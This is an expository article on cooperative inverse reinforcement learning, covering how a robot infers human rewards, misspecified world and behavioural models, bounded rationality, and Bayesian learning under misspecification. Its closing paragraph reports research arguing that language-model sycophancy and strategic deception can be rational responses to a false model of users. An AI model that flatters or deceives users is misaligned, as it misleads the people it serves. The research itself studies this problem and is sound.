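# Misspecified world models and bounded rationality in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

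## Learning what a person wants from what they do

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical framework for machines that help a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a game in which a human and a robot share one reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on. The robot has to work this out from what the human does. The framework also assumes that both players know how the world responds to their actions, but real people and machines often don't, and neither has unlimited time to think. The effect of these limits depends on how the robot infers a goal from behaviour, and the method for doing that is older than CIRL.

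### States, actions and values

Ana carries a cup of coffee from her kitchen to her sofa every morning. She can walk straight across a pale rug or go around it through the hallway, which takes longer. A household robot watches her and will later carry the coffee for her.

Researchers usually describe a problem like this as a Markov decision process. Its *states* are the situations Ana can be in: in the kitchen with the coffee, in the hallway with it, at the sofa with it, or standing over a stain. Her *actions* in the kitchen are "cross" and "go round". The *transition function* T, or dynamics, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. Suppose crossing gets the coffee to the sofa nine times in ten and otherwise spills it on the rug, while going round by the hallway never spills it but takes one extra step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only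 on the present state and action, not on how Ana reached that state.

The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. In this example, it is 10 for coffee at the sofa, −θ for a spill and 0 otherwise. The reward parameter θ sets how much Ana minds a stain, and only she knows its value. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.8, coffee that arrives one step late is worth 8 instead of 10.

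A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. To compare actions one needs their long-run value Q(s, a), which is the expected total of discounted reward if Ana takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. In the kitchen:

Q(cross) = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × θ = 9 − 0.1θ

Q(go round) = 0.8 × 10 = 8

If Ana does not mind stains at all (θ = 0), crossing scores 9 and going round scores 8. If she minds them a lot (θ = 20), crossing scores 7 and going round still scores 8. The two routes tie at θ = 10.

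### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies the reverse problem of finding the reward function behind behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Russell had stated the problem in 1998 with three inputs: the agent's behaviour, what the agent senses, and a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) repeats these inputs. The learner was therefore assumed to have a world model from the beginning.

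A robot that learns Ana's reward can apply it in new circumstances, where a copied habit may fail. If she moves the rug into the hallway, a robot that has copied "go by the hallway" will walk onto it, but one that knows how much she minds stains can work out a new route.

Taking the optimality assumption literally makes the inference brittle, though, because a single mistake can lead the robot to a wrong conclusion. If Ana goes round on Monday, the robot infers that θ is at least 10. If she is half asleep on Tuesday and crosses, it infers that θ is also at most 10, so it has to believe that θ is exactly 10.

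The usual repair is to assume that people are *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational. They take better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 Ana chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always takes the best action. With only two actions, all that matters is the gap between their values multiplied by β. In this example the gap is 1 either way, so the chances that Ana goes round are:

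| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana minds stains (θ = 20) | 73% | 95% |
| Ana does not mind them (θ = 0) | 27% | 5% |

The same formula is also used outside robotics. Developers of language models ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward to their choices. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this step typically relies on the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β. In the common version, β is 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

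### Updating on what Ana does

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir combined the noisily rational formula with Bayes' rule. The robot starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function. After each action the person takes, the robot multiplies the probability of each reward function by the chance that a person with that reward function would have acted this way, then rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

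Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to θ = 20 and 70% to θ = 0, and assumes β = 1. Ana goes round.

θ = 20: 0.30 × 0.73 = 0.219

θ = 0: 0.70 × 0.27 = 0.189

P(θ = 20 | Ana went round) = 0.219 / (0.219 + 0.189) ≈ 0.54

A second trip by the hallway takes this to 76%, and a third to 90%.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot that has finished learning minimizes its expected loss by planning as if the reward were the average over its posterior. A robot that can still ask or watch may do better by finding out more. Before the robot in our example saw anything, its average θ was 6, so it would have crossed the rug. After seeing one trip, its average is about 10.8, just above the value at which the two routes tie, so it goes round.

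In simulations on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and good but not optimal demonstrators, their method recovered the reward more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. The learner in these tests had the correct transition function.

How quickly the robot becomes confident depends heavily on the β it assumes. If it had assumed β = 3, the first trip alone would have raised its belief from 30% to 90%, which takes three trips at β = 1. If Ana's true β is 1, a robot that assumes 3 is far too confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that a robot does better when it estimates β.

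### Three things the robot can get wrong

A wrong β is an error about Ana. The robot can also be wrong about the rug, or about what there is to want.

Suppose the robot has a wrong world model, in which crossing the rug never causes a spill. It then calculates that crossing is worth 10 and going round 8, whatever θ is. It therefore expects Ana to go round with the same probability, about 12% at β = 1, whether she hates stains or ignores them. The two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so the robot's error about spills keeps it from learning anything about Ana, and its 30% stays at 30% however many trips it watches. When its turn comes, it carries the coffee straight across the rug and spills one cup in ten.

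**The behavioural model** is the robot's assumption about how a person's actions depend on what they want and believe. It includes β, the options the person had, and what the person knew. The robot often has to guess the options, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. If the hallway door was locked, for example, the robot can't infer from Ana's walk across the rug whether she cares about stains. Wrong assumptions about what the person knew can also mislead the robot. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A robot that assumes people know everything relevant will conclude that this person wanted a walk. The same problem can arise in real data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness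 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that hospital records may omit things the clinician saw at the time, making near-optimal treatment look like a mistake and the learned reward misleading.

**The set of possible rewards.** Perhaps Ana takes the hallway to look in on a sleeping child. The robot has only two hypotheses, both about stains, so each trip makes it more confident that she minds them. After ten trips it is more than 99.9% sure. Its behaviour will look right until someone takes the rug away for cleaning. Then the robot will walk across the bare floor, while Ana will still take the hallway. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, a robot that optimises only some of the features a person cares about can end up with a policy that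 is arbitrarily bad for that person.

### Misspecification and its look-alikes

A set of hypotheses is *misspecified* when it does not contain the truth, as in all three errors above. An outside observer can easily confuse misspecification with more ordinary problems.

The robot is *uncertain* after one trip, when it is 54% sure that Ana minds stains. The true θ is on its list, and more mornings will show whether she does.

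*Noise* is random error, such as Ana's slip on the sleepy Tuesday. At β = 1, an Ana who minds stains still crosses the rug on about 27% of mornings. The formula allows for these slips, but they average out over many mornings only if they are random. Horter and colleagues stress that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as random noise, while many human errors lean in one direction. For example, when told about an outspoken philosophy graduate named Linda, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first can't be more likely than the second. Asking more people does not remove this error, so a model that treats it as noise is misspecified.

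*Partial identifiability* means that even unlimited data leave several reward functions equally well supported. Halving every reward in Ana's kitchen, so that coffee is worth 5 and a stain −10, and doubling β from 1 to 2 leaves every choice probability the same. A robot could not tell the two cases apart however many mornings it watched. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in a related model of choice, a demonstrator with a different β is equivalent to one with a rescaled reward. This ambiguity is mostly harmless, since halving every reward does not change the best action. Other ambiguities are more serious. Ramachandran and Amir draw a small problem with four states in which a large reward at any one of three states would explain the same policy. A robot that picked the wrong one could behave very badly in a new building. Better data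 of the same kind would not help, because the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recall in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

A robot with a misspecified model of a person can become confident in a wrong conclusion about what that person wants. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last one. Their first model assumed that Alice is optimal apart from random noise. After she had waited six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A second model, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting (a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs), never did. When Alice finally did the work, the first model's estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started, because the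 model could explain the whole episode only by a large amount of noise.

### Bounded rationality

Alice and the sleepy Ana fall short of the ideal decision-maker, and the economist Herbert Simon thought that a theory of choice should begin from such shortfalls. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that standard theory requires people to rank every possible outcome and work out which action leads to the best one. He saw no evidence that anyone does this in situations of any complexity. He proposed to treat limits on computation as part of the problem a person faces, like the limit on how fast they can run. One way to cope is to stop searching on finding an outcome that is good enough. Simon tried this on two chess positions. Looking ahead sixteen moves gives about 10²⁴ legal lines of play, but he needed to consider fewer than 100. He introduced the term *bounded rationality*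 in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, and it now covers a wide range of theories. Here it means decision-making limited by time, memory or computation.

The noisily rational formula is arguably a model of a person who settles for good enough. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that her choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best reward and are otherwise as random as possible. A wider margin means a lower β. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality, and one of Simon's examples suggests why. A man selling his house decides to take any offer above $15,000. He accepts the first, for $16,000, though someone might have offered $25,000 had he waited. A robot that assumes he had both offers at once, and chose between them with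 a little noise, will conclude that he does not care much about money.

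## The CIRL game and what both players must know

So far the robot has watched Ana and then acted alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the person and the robot into one game, where both act and can respond to each other. They argue that someone who makes coffee efficiently, as though nobody were watching, is a poor teacher. The person would teach better by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot would learn better by asking what the button with the steam symbol does.

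### The elements of the game

The definition of a CIRL game, or assistance game, has eight elements. Most are familiar from Ana's kitchen, but there are now two sets of actions.

| Element | Meaning | In Ana's home |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | where the coffee is, and whether it has spilled |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | cross the rug, go round, wait |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | the same three |
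| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | crossing spills the coffee one time in ten |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | 0 and 20 |
| R | the reward at each step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | 10 for coffee at the sofa, −θ for a spill |
| P₀ | the probability of each combination of starting state and θ | coffee in the kitchen, with a 30% chance that θ = 20 |
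| γ | the discount factor | 0.8 |

Play runs as follows:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
2. Both players observe the current state.
3. Both choose an action at the same time.
4. Each sees what the other did, and both receive the reward.
5. Chance draws the next state from T, and play returns to step 2. θ stays the same throughout.

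The order of moves can vary. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first at each step and the robot sees her move before it responds.

The robot does not observe the reward it receives in step 4, and its policy may depend only on past states and actions. If it could observe the reward, a value of −20 after a spill would immediately reveal θ. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant does observe its reward. In that game, θ can change from round to round, and the assistant still can't work out what its other actions would have earned.

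A pair of policies, πᴴ for the human and πᴿ for the robot, earns on average

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The sum is over the time steps t, and the average is over the randomness in P₀, T and the two policies. An *optimal policy pair* maximizes J. Because both players earn the same reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so designers don't need to add a separate reward for teaching or learning.

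### What the players share

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state three of the shared assumptions outright: both players observe the state, observe each other's actions, and know the prior over θ. Only the human's knowledge of θ is private.

The other assumptions come from the optimal policy pair, the pair that maximizes J. J is an average over T, so finding this pair requires knowing T, both sets of actions, the form of R and the discount factor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the pair as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Both policies are calculated together using the same T, so under the optimal pair the human acts as someone who knows what the robot's actions will do, and the robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she knows this.

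Later work often states the assumption explicitly. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) assumes that both agents know the transition function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) assumes that all the parameters of the assistance game are *common knowledge*, meaning that each player knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

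Whether CIRL needs an assumption that strong depends on who does the planning. If an engineer could program both players with an optimal pair of policies, neither would have to know anything about what the other knows. But a real human has to work out her own policy, which only makes sense if she expects the robot to use the same model.

Agents can also learn without a known model. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), they have no access to the transition or reward function and can learn only from the observations and rewards that follow their actions.

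Researchers have also relaxed the assumption that both players fully observe the state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give each player its own partial view of the world. They prove that an assistant with exactly the human's goals must sometimes choose an action that leaves her with less information, even when an otherwise equivalent action would leave her with more. This can happen when the assistant knows something she does not, because its choice of what to hide can signal what it knows. But she can interpret the signal only if she knows how the assistant behaves. They also show that a human who knows the assistant's policy and the full specification of the game, including T, can form well-calibrated beliefs about the world. If she is unsure of the policy, a well-calibrated prior over policies is enough.

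### One planner for two players

Planning for two players with different information is hard because each has to reason about what the other knows. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who sees only what all the players can see. The coordinator gives each player a *prescription*, a rule that assigns an action to each thing the player might privately know.

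In the smallest example, two players each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and together they have 256 pairs. The coordinator can look at the shared bit first and compare only 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each of its two values, or 32 in all. The coordinator can still match the best pair of strategies, because every pair corresponds to some way of issuing prescriptions.

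A CIRL game is an especially simple case, because the robot has no private information and the human's consists of θ alone. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take and gives the human a rule that maps each θ to an action, such as "cross if θ = 0, go round if θ = 20". It then sees what she does and updates its belief about θ. This turns the game into a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a problem in which a single agent can't see the full state and acts on its beliefs about that state. The hidden state combines s and θ, so the four states in Ana's kitchen and two values of θ give eight combinations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every policy pair in the game has an equivalent coordinator policy with the same expected reward. The POMDP is far easier to solve than a general two-player problem with private information, though solving it can still take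 a lot of computation.

The robot updates its belief b by Bayes' rule, as it did when it watched Ana, but the chance of each action, P(aᴴ | s, b, θ), now comes from the human's policy in the game. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stress, the update depends on the whole policy, not just the action she took. For example, what the robot learns about Ana from her trip through the hallway depends on what she would have done if she hadn't minded stains.

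The robot's belief b is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that it contains everything in the history that matters for choosing future actions well. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief about the hidden state, and in CIRL both players can see s, so only θ is hidden from the robot. If two different weeks of watching Ana lead to the same state and the same belief, the robot can act identically after both. There is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on s and b, and the human's only on s, b and θ.

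The human's policy therefore takes the robot's belief as an input. She can compute this belief because she has seen everything the robot has seen, starts from the same prior and knows how it interprets her actions. If she is wrong about any of these, she will respond to a belief the robot does not have.

The proof also assumes that T is correct. A robot that remembers only s and its belief about θ has no record of how often coffee has spilled. If its T is wrong, it may have discarded the evidence that would have revealed the error.

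### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, one of each, or two staples. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples, and the game ends.

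Suppose that θ = 0.49 and that the human makes whatever is worth most on her own turn. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to act this way infers that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, and the pair earns 46.92 in total. If she had made one of each, she would have earned 0.02 less on her turn, but the robot would have made 50 of each and earned 4.1 more on its turn, for a total of 51.

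A human who takes the robot's response into account is really choosing between three totals:

- 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ)
- 51 of each, worth 51
- 92 paperclips, worth 92θ

The middle option is best when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554, so the human should make one of each throughout that range. A human who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. When the robot sees one of each, it infers that θ lies in this range. Its average estimate is 0.5, so 50 of each is still its best response, and neither player has a reason to change. On average over all values of θ, the pair earns about 69.27, compared with 69 when the human ignores the robot. The gain is small because her choice changes for only about 11% of the possible values.

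### The optimal pair and the coordination problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between computing an optimal policy pair and solving a CIRL game. A real robot must also handle uncertainty about which strategy the human is following. The paperclip example shows why this uncertainty matters even when both players know T perfectly.

Suppose the human and the robot use a backwards code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". If θ = 1, so that staples are worthless, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and they earn 90. They would earn 92, the best possible total, if both used the ordinary code. But if only the human switched to it, the robot would respond to her two paperclips with 90 staples, and they would earn 2. Nayyar and colleagues call the backwards pair of strategies person-by-person optimal, because neither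 player can do better alone, though the two could do better together.

Emmons and colleagues point out that some games have several optimal policy pairs. Even two perfect planners could therefore choose policies from different pairs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes someone can program both players, which may not be feasible when one is a person. They leave open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

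Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have since made progress on this for a repeated game. In their algorithm, the human works out a good pair from the values of θ so far, plays her half and rarely changes it, which gives the assistant time to learn its own half from the rewards. Over n rounds, the two earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as n^(3/4). If they start with a shared map from sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the shortfall grows roughly as √n. Over 10,000 rounds, the two shortfalls would be 1,000 and 100, before constant factors. The result requires the human to follow the algorithm. It also covers only games in which no state carries over between rounds, so it doesn't address mistaken beliefs about a transition function.

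### A human with the wrong model

Suppose the players agree on the ordinary code but disagree about what the robot can do. In the original example, each action's name includes the quantities. To treat the disagreement as one about T, we can call the robot's middle action a "mixed run" and let T determine how many items it produces. The robot knows the true number is 50 of each, but the human thinks it is 60.

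She now expects a total of 61 from making one of each, so she does this for any θ between 31/92 and 61/92, or about 0.337 and 0.663. At θ = 0.6, she would get only 55.2 from 92 paperclips, so she makes one of each. The robot responds with a mixed run, and the pair earns 51 instead of 55.2.

The robot also draws the wrong conclusion about what the human wants. It assumes that she knows about the 50, so it infers that θ lies between 0.446 and 0.554 and assigns zero probability to the true value, 0.6. The human reasoned correctly from a false belief, and she will do the same thing every time until that belief changes.

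Her mistake lowers the total for about 22% of the possible values of θ. On average the pair now earns about 68.18, less than the 69 it would earn if she ignored the robot. Taking the robot into account raised the average by 25/92, and being wrong about it lowers the average by 100/92, four times as much.

Even if she sees the robot's output, she might not be able to correct its error. Suppose she notices that it made only 50 of each, and the two play again the next day with the same θ and the same rules. She correctly makes two paperclips. The robot has already ruled out every θ for which she would do that, so her action has probability zero under every remaining hypothesis, and the update under Bayes' rule is zero divided by zero. A robot that assumed she was noisily rational would have kept some probability on θ = 0.6 and could recover, given enough days.

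### Three versions of T

CIRL assumes that the true transition function, T, is the same as the one the human believes, Tᴴ, and the one the robot believes, Tᴿ. If any two of these differ, the third must differ from at least one of them. For instance, if the human is right and the robot is wrong, they also disagree with each other.

The office example shows what happens at θ = 0.6 when one or both players believe that a mixed run makes 60 of each. Each player assumes the other shares its belief.

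| Who believes 60 | Human makes | Robot infers that θ is | Includes 0.6? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | two paperclips | above 0.554 | yes | 55.2 |
| the human | one of each | 0.446 to 0.554 | no | 51 |
| the robot | two paperclips | above 0.663 | no | 55.2 |
| both | one of each | 0.337 to 0.663 | yes | 51 |

The robot's inference is sound whenever the two players agree, even if both are wrong. The total is as high as it can be whenever the human is right. When only the robot is wrong, it forms a false belief about θ but happens to make the right product anyway. That won't always happen. The robot that thought rugs were safe misjudged only T, and it spilled one cup in ten. If both players are wrong in different ways, neither a sound inference nor the highest total is guaranteed.

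Research on reward learning has mostly studied the case where only the human is wrong about the dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, let the human's beliefs about the dynamics differ from reality, but assume the machine knows the real dynamics or has learned them separately. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, likewise give the robot the true model and treat the human's as unknown. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that stays out of a living room because it would get stuck on the hardwood floor. An owner who does not know this gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty, and the robot may misjudge what the owner wants. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call the assumption that Tᴴ = T the "matched-dynamics assumption", and observe that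 researchers often make it without realizing it.

A robot can drop this assumption by forming a separate estimate of Tᴴ. If the office robot knew that the human expected 60 of each, it would correctly infer from her choice that θ lies between 0.337 and 0.663. But its average estimate would still be 0.5, so it would still make a mixed run and the pair would earn 51. To do better, the robot would have to tell her what it can really make before she chooses.

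Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of CIRL that interaction could in theory correct such mismatches. They doubt that it always will, because a cautious person may never let the robot try the action that would prove them wrong. This can happen in the office example if the human thinks that a mixed run makes only 40 of each. She then expects making one of each to be worth 41, while the better of the other two options is always worth at least 46. So she never makes one of each, the robot never does a mixed run, and she never finds out that it would have made 50 of each.

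## Bayesian learning when no hypothesis is true

The human who wrongly thinks that a mixed run makes only 40 of each could correct her error after seeing a single mixed run. Evidence is less useful to a learner whose hypotheses are all false, because Bayes' rule only moves probability from one false hypothesis to another. The learner can become almost certain of one of them.

### The least wrong hypothesis

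Where the probability ends up depends on the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how badly a hypothesis q predicts data that really come from a distribution p. It is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using q in place of p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible observations x. The divergence is zero if q is the truth and positive otherwise.

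Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability on a set of hypotheses he called the asymptotic carrier. In the standard case, these are the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, among those with positive prior probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a version of this result for much larger sets of hypotheses in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*.

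The reason is simple for two hypotheses, h₁ and h₂. Each observation changes the log-odds between them by the log of the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. After n independent observations, this comes to roughly

log-odds for h₁ ≈ starting log-odds + n × [ D(p‖h₂) − D(p‖h₁) ]

Any difference in divergence, however small, is multiplied by n, so the odds grow exponentially.

Suppose a robot watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.6. It starts with even odds. The hypotheses' divergences from the true distribution are 0.223 and 0.020, so 0.6 is less wrong. Each head triples the odds for 0.6 and each tail halves them. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds for 0.6 are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to 1.

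The robot is now almost certain, wrongly, that the coin favours heads. It has compared 0.6 only with 0.2. If it had also considered a fair coin, after 1,000 tosses it would typically have preferred that hypothesis to 0.6 by about 730 million to 1. It could also have noticed the problem by checking its predictions against the tosses. A coin with a 0.6 chance of heads should give about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, and 500 is more than six standard deviations below that.

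Now suppose the two hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds depend only on the lead of heads over tails. Over 100 tosses the standard deviation of this lead is 10, and a lead of 10 in either direction gives odds of about 58 to 1. More than a third of runs produce odds at least that lopsided, and chance alone determines which hypothesis they favour.

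More data makes this worse. After 10,000 tosses the standard deviation of the lead is 100, which corresponds to odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. But the lead returns to zero repeatedly, so the robot keeps switching between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Berk likewise gave an example in which the posterior never converges.

High confidence in a hypothesis therefore shows only that it has predicted better than its rivals, sometimes just by chance. This is how the robot in Ana's kitchen could become so sure that she was visiting a sleeping child because of stains.

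### When the posterior misses even the best hypothesis

A learner with a false model ends up with the best hypothesis it has if it has only a few hypotheses, its observations are independent, and one hypothesis is closest to the truth. With larger sets of hypotheses this can fail, although Berk's result might suggest otherwise. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found such a failure in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics.

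In one experiment, a Bayesian learner fitted a curve to points. A fair coin decided whether each point was exactly (0, 0). If it wasn't, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. The learner considered polynomials up to degree 50 and assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere. That assumption was false, because the points at (0, 0) had no noise, but the learner's other assumptions were true.

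The best available hypothesis was the flat line y = 0, which has the smallest KL divergence and gives the correct average of y for every x. But after 100 points, the learner's curve still bent towards the noise and predicted badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at (0, 0), the same method worked very well, even though it had only half the data and the missing points lay exactly on the right line.

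This happens partly because a point lying exactly on a curve is more probable under a hypothesis with less noise. The easy points therefore favour hypotheses with very little noise, and these can explain the scattered points only with a curve that bends towards them.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, only four variables mattered, but the learner could use up to 50 in some runs and up to 100 in others. It chose models that were too complex and was overconfident, underestimating its errors. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50, which suggests that it would never recover if the number of variables were unlimited. Grünwald and van Ommen did not prove this, though Grünwald and Langford had proved that such a failure can happen in a more artificial problem. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their example as "evilly chosen" and say that whether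 real data cause the same trouble needs further study. In their experiments, the problem largely disappeared when the learner gave the data less weight than Bayes' rule does.

### Beliefs that create their own evidence

A robot that acts on its beliefs affects what it sees next, so the least wrong hypothesis can depend on what the robot does. This differs from predicting coin flips, where the robot's beliefs don't affect how the coin lands.

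Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's idea to this situation. They start from the true probability of each outcome y after each action x, written Q(y | x), and a set of hypotheses Q_θ(y | x) that the learner considers possible. Here θ stands for any unknown feature of the world, not just for what a person wants. If the learner takes action x with probability σ(x), the misfit of a hypothesis is

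K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) D( Q(· | x) ‖ Q_θ(· | x) )

Errors about frequent actions count heavily, and errors about actions that the learner never takes do not count at all. A *Berk-Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour σ, together with a belief, that meets two conditions:

1. Every action the learner takes is optimal given its belief.
2. The belief puts all its probability on hypotheses that minimize K(σ, θ).

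With several players, both conditions apply to each player. A Berk-Nash equilibrium does not require correct beliefs, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium does, but only beliefs that fit best among the hypotheses the player considers. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

In one of their examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so her words have no effect. But she assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus the effect of her words, plus noise. She overlooks *regression to the mean*, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. She wants the second performance to be good, but she also dislikes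 being insincere. Criticizing a good performance s, or praising a bad one, lowers her utility by 2|s|.

Suppose she begins sincerely, criticizing every performance below 0 and praising every one above it. The performances she criticizes average −0.80 and the ones that follow average 0, so students seem to improve by 0.80 after criticism. They likewise seem to get worse by 0.80 after praise. She concludes that criticism is better than praise by 1.60, which makes it worth criticizing any performance up to 0.80.

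She now praises only very good performances, and these are followed by even bigger drops. If she keeps adjusting this way, she ends up criticizing everything below about 0.88, which is 81% of all performances. By then she believes criticism raises the next performance by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. Within her model, no other belief fits her experience better. If she had praised and criticized at random, she would have seen no difference between the two.

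Sometimes an agent with a wrong model cannot settle on one action, because the results of each action make another look better. In another of their examples, a monopolist can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, for revenue of 68, or charge 10 and sell 2, for revenue of 20. It assumes that demand follows a straight line, but the lines it considers do not include the correct one. If it always charges 2, the line that best fits its sales predicts 10 sales at the high price, for revenue of 100, so it raises the price. If it always charges 10, every best-fitting line predicts at least 26 sales at the low price, for revenue of at least 52, so it cuts the price. In the only equilibrium, it charges 10 in one period out of 36.

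### The right model with the wrong data

If the players' hypotheses include the truth, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is also a *self-confirming equilibrium*. The players' beliefs then match everything they observe but can be false about actions they never take. The human who expects 40 of each from a mixed run is an example, provided she considered 50 possible from the start.

A learner can also get stuck in ways other than never trying an action. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) studies a learner that has the right model, updates by Bayes' rule and collects new data forever. It could be a firm that buys x units of advertising and sells α + βx on average, but does not know α or β. If x units cost x²/2, the best choice of x is β. Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It buys 8 units and expects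 sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. The true average is 10 + 10 × 8, which is also 90, so nothing surprises the firm. It earns 58 per period, when it could earn 60 by buying 10 units.

The firm could discover its error by varying its spending, but it bases its spending on its beliefs, so the spending varies less as the beliefs settle. For a broad class of smooth decision rules, Kaji and colleagues prove that the estimate of β converges to a wrong value with probability one, for almost every true value of α and β. Firms that start with the same beliefs can reach opposite errors, depending on chance outcomes. The result also covers automated systems that maximize a fixed objective in each period. It does not cover rules that hold the predicted outcome at a target, and complete learning can be likely under those rules.

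*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) studies decision-makers who plan ahead and value information. It also finds that there are typically many false equilibrium beliefs besides the true one.

The firm can learn the truth by deliberately changing its spending now and then. A false model needs a different remedy, because a robot that considers only the probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 will never discover that the coin is fair, however many times it tosses it.

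### Sycophancy as a rational mistake

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to language models. They argue that *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users who are wrong, can be a rational response to a false model of what users want. They make similar arguments about hallucination and strategic deception.

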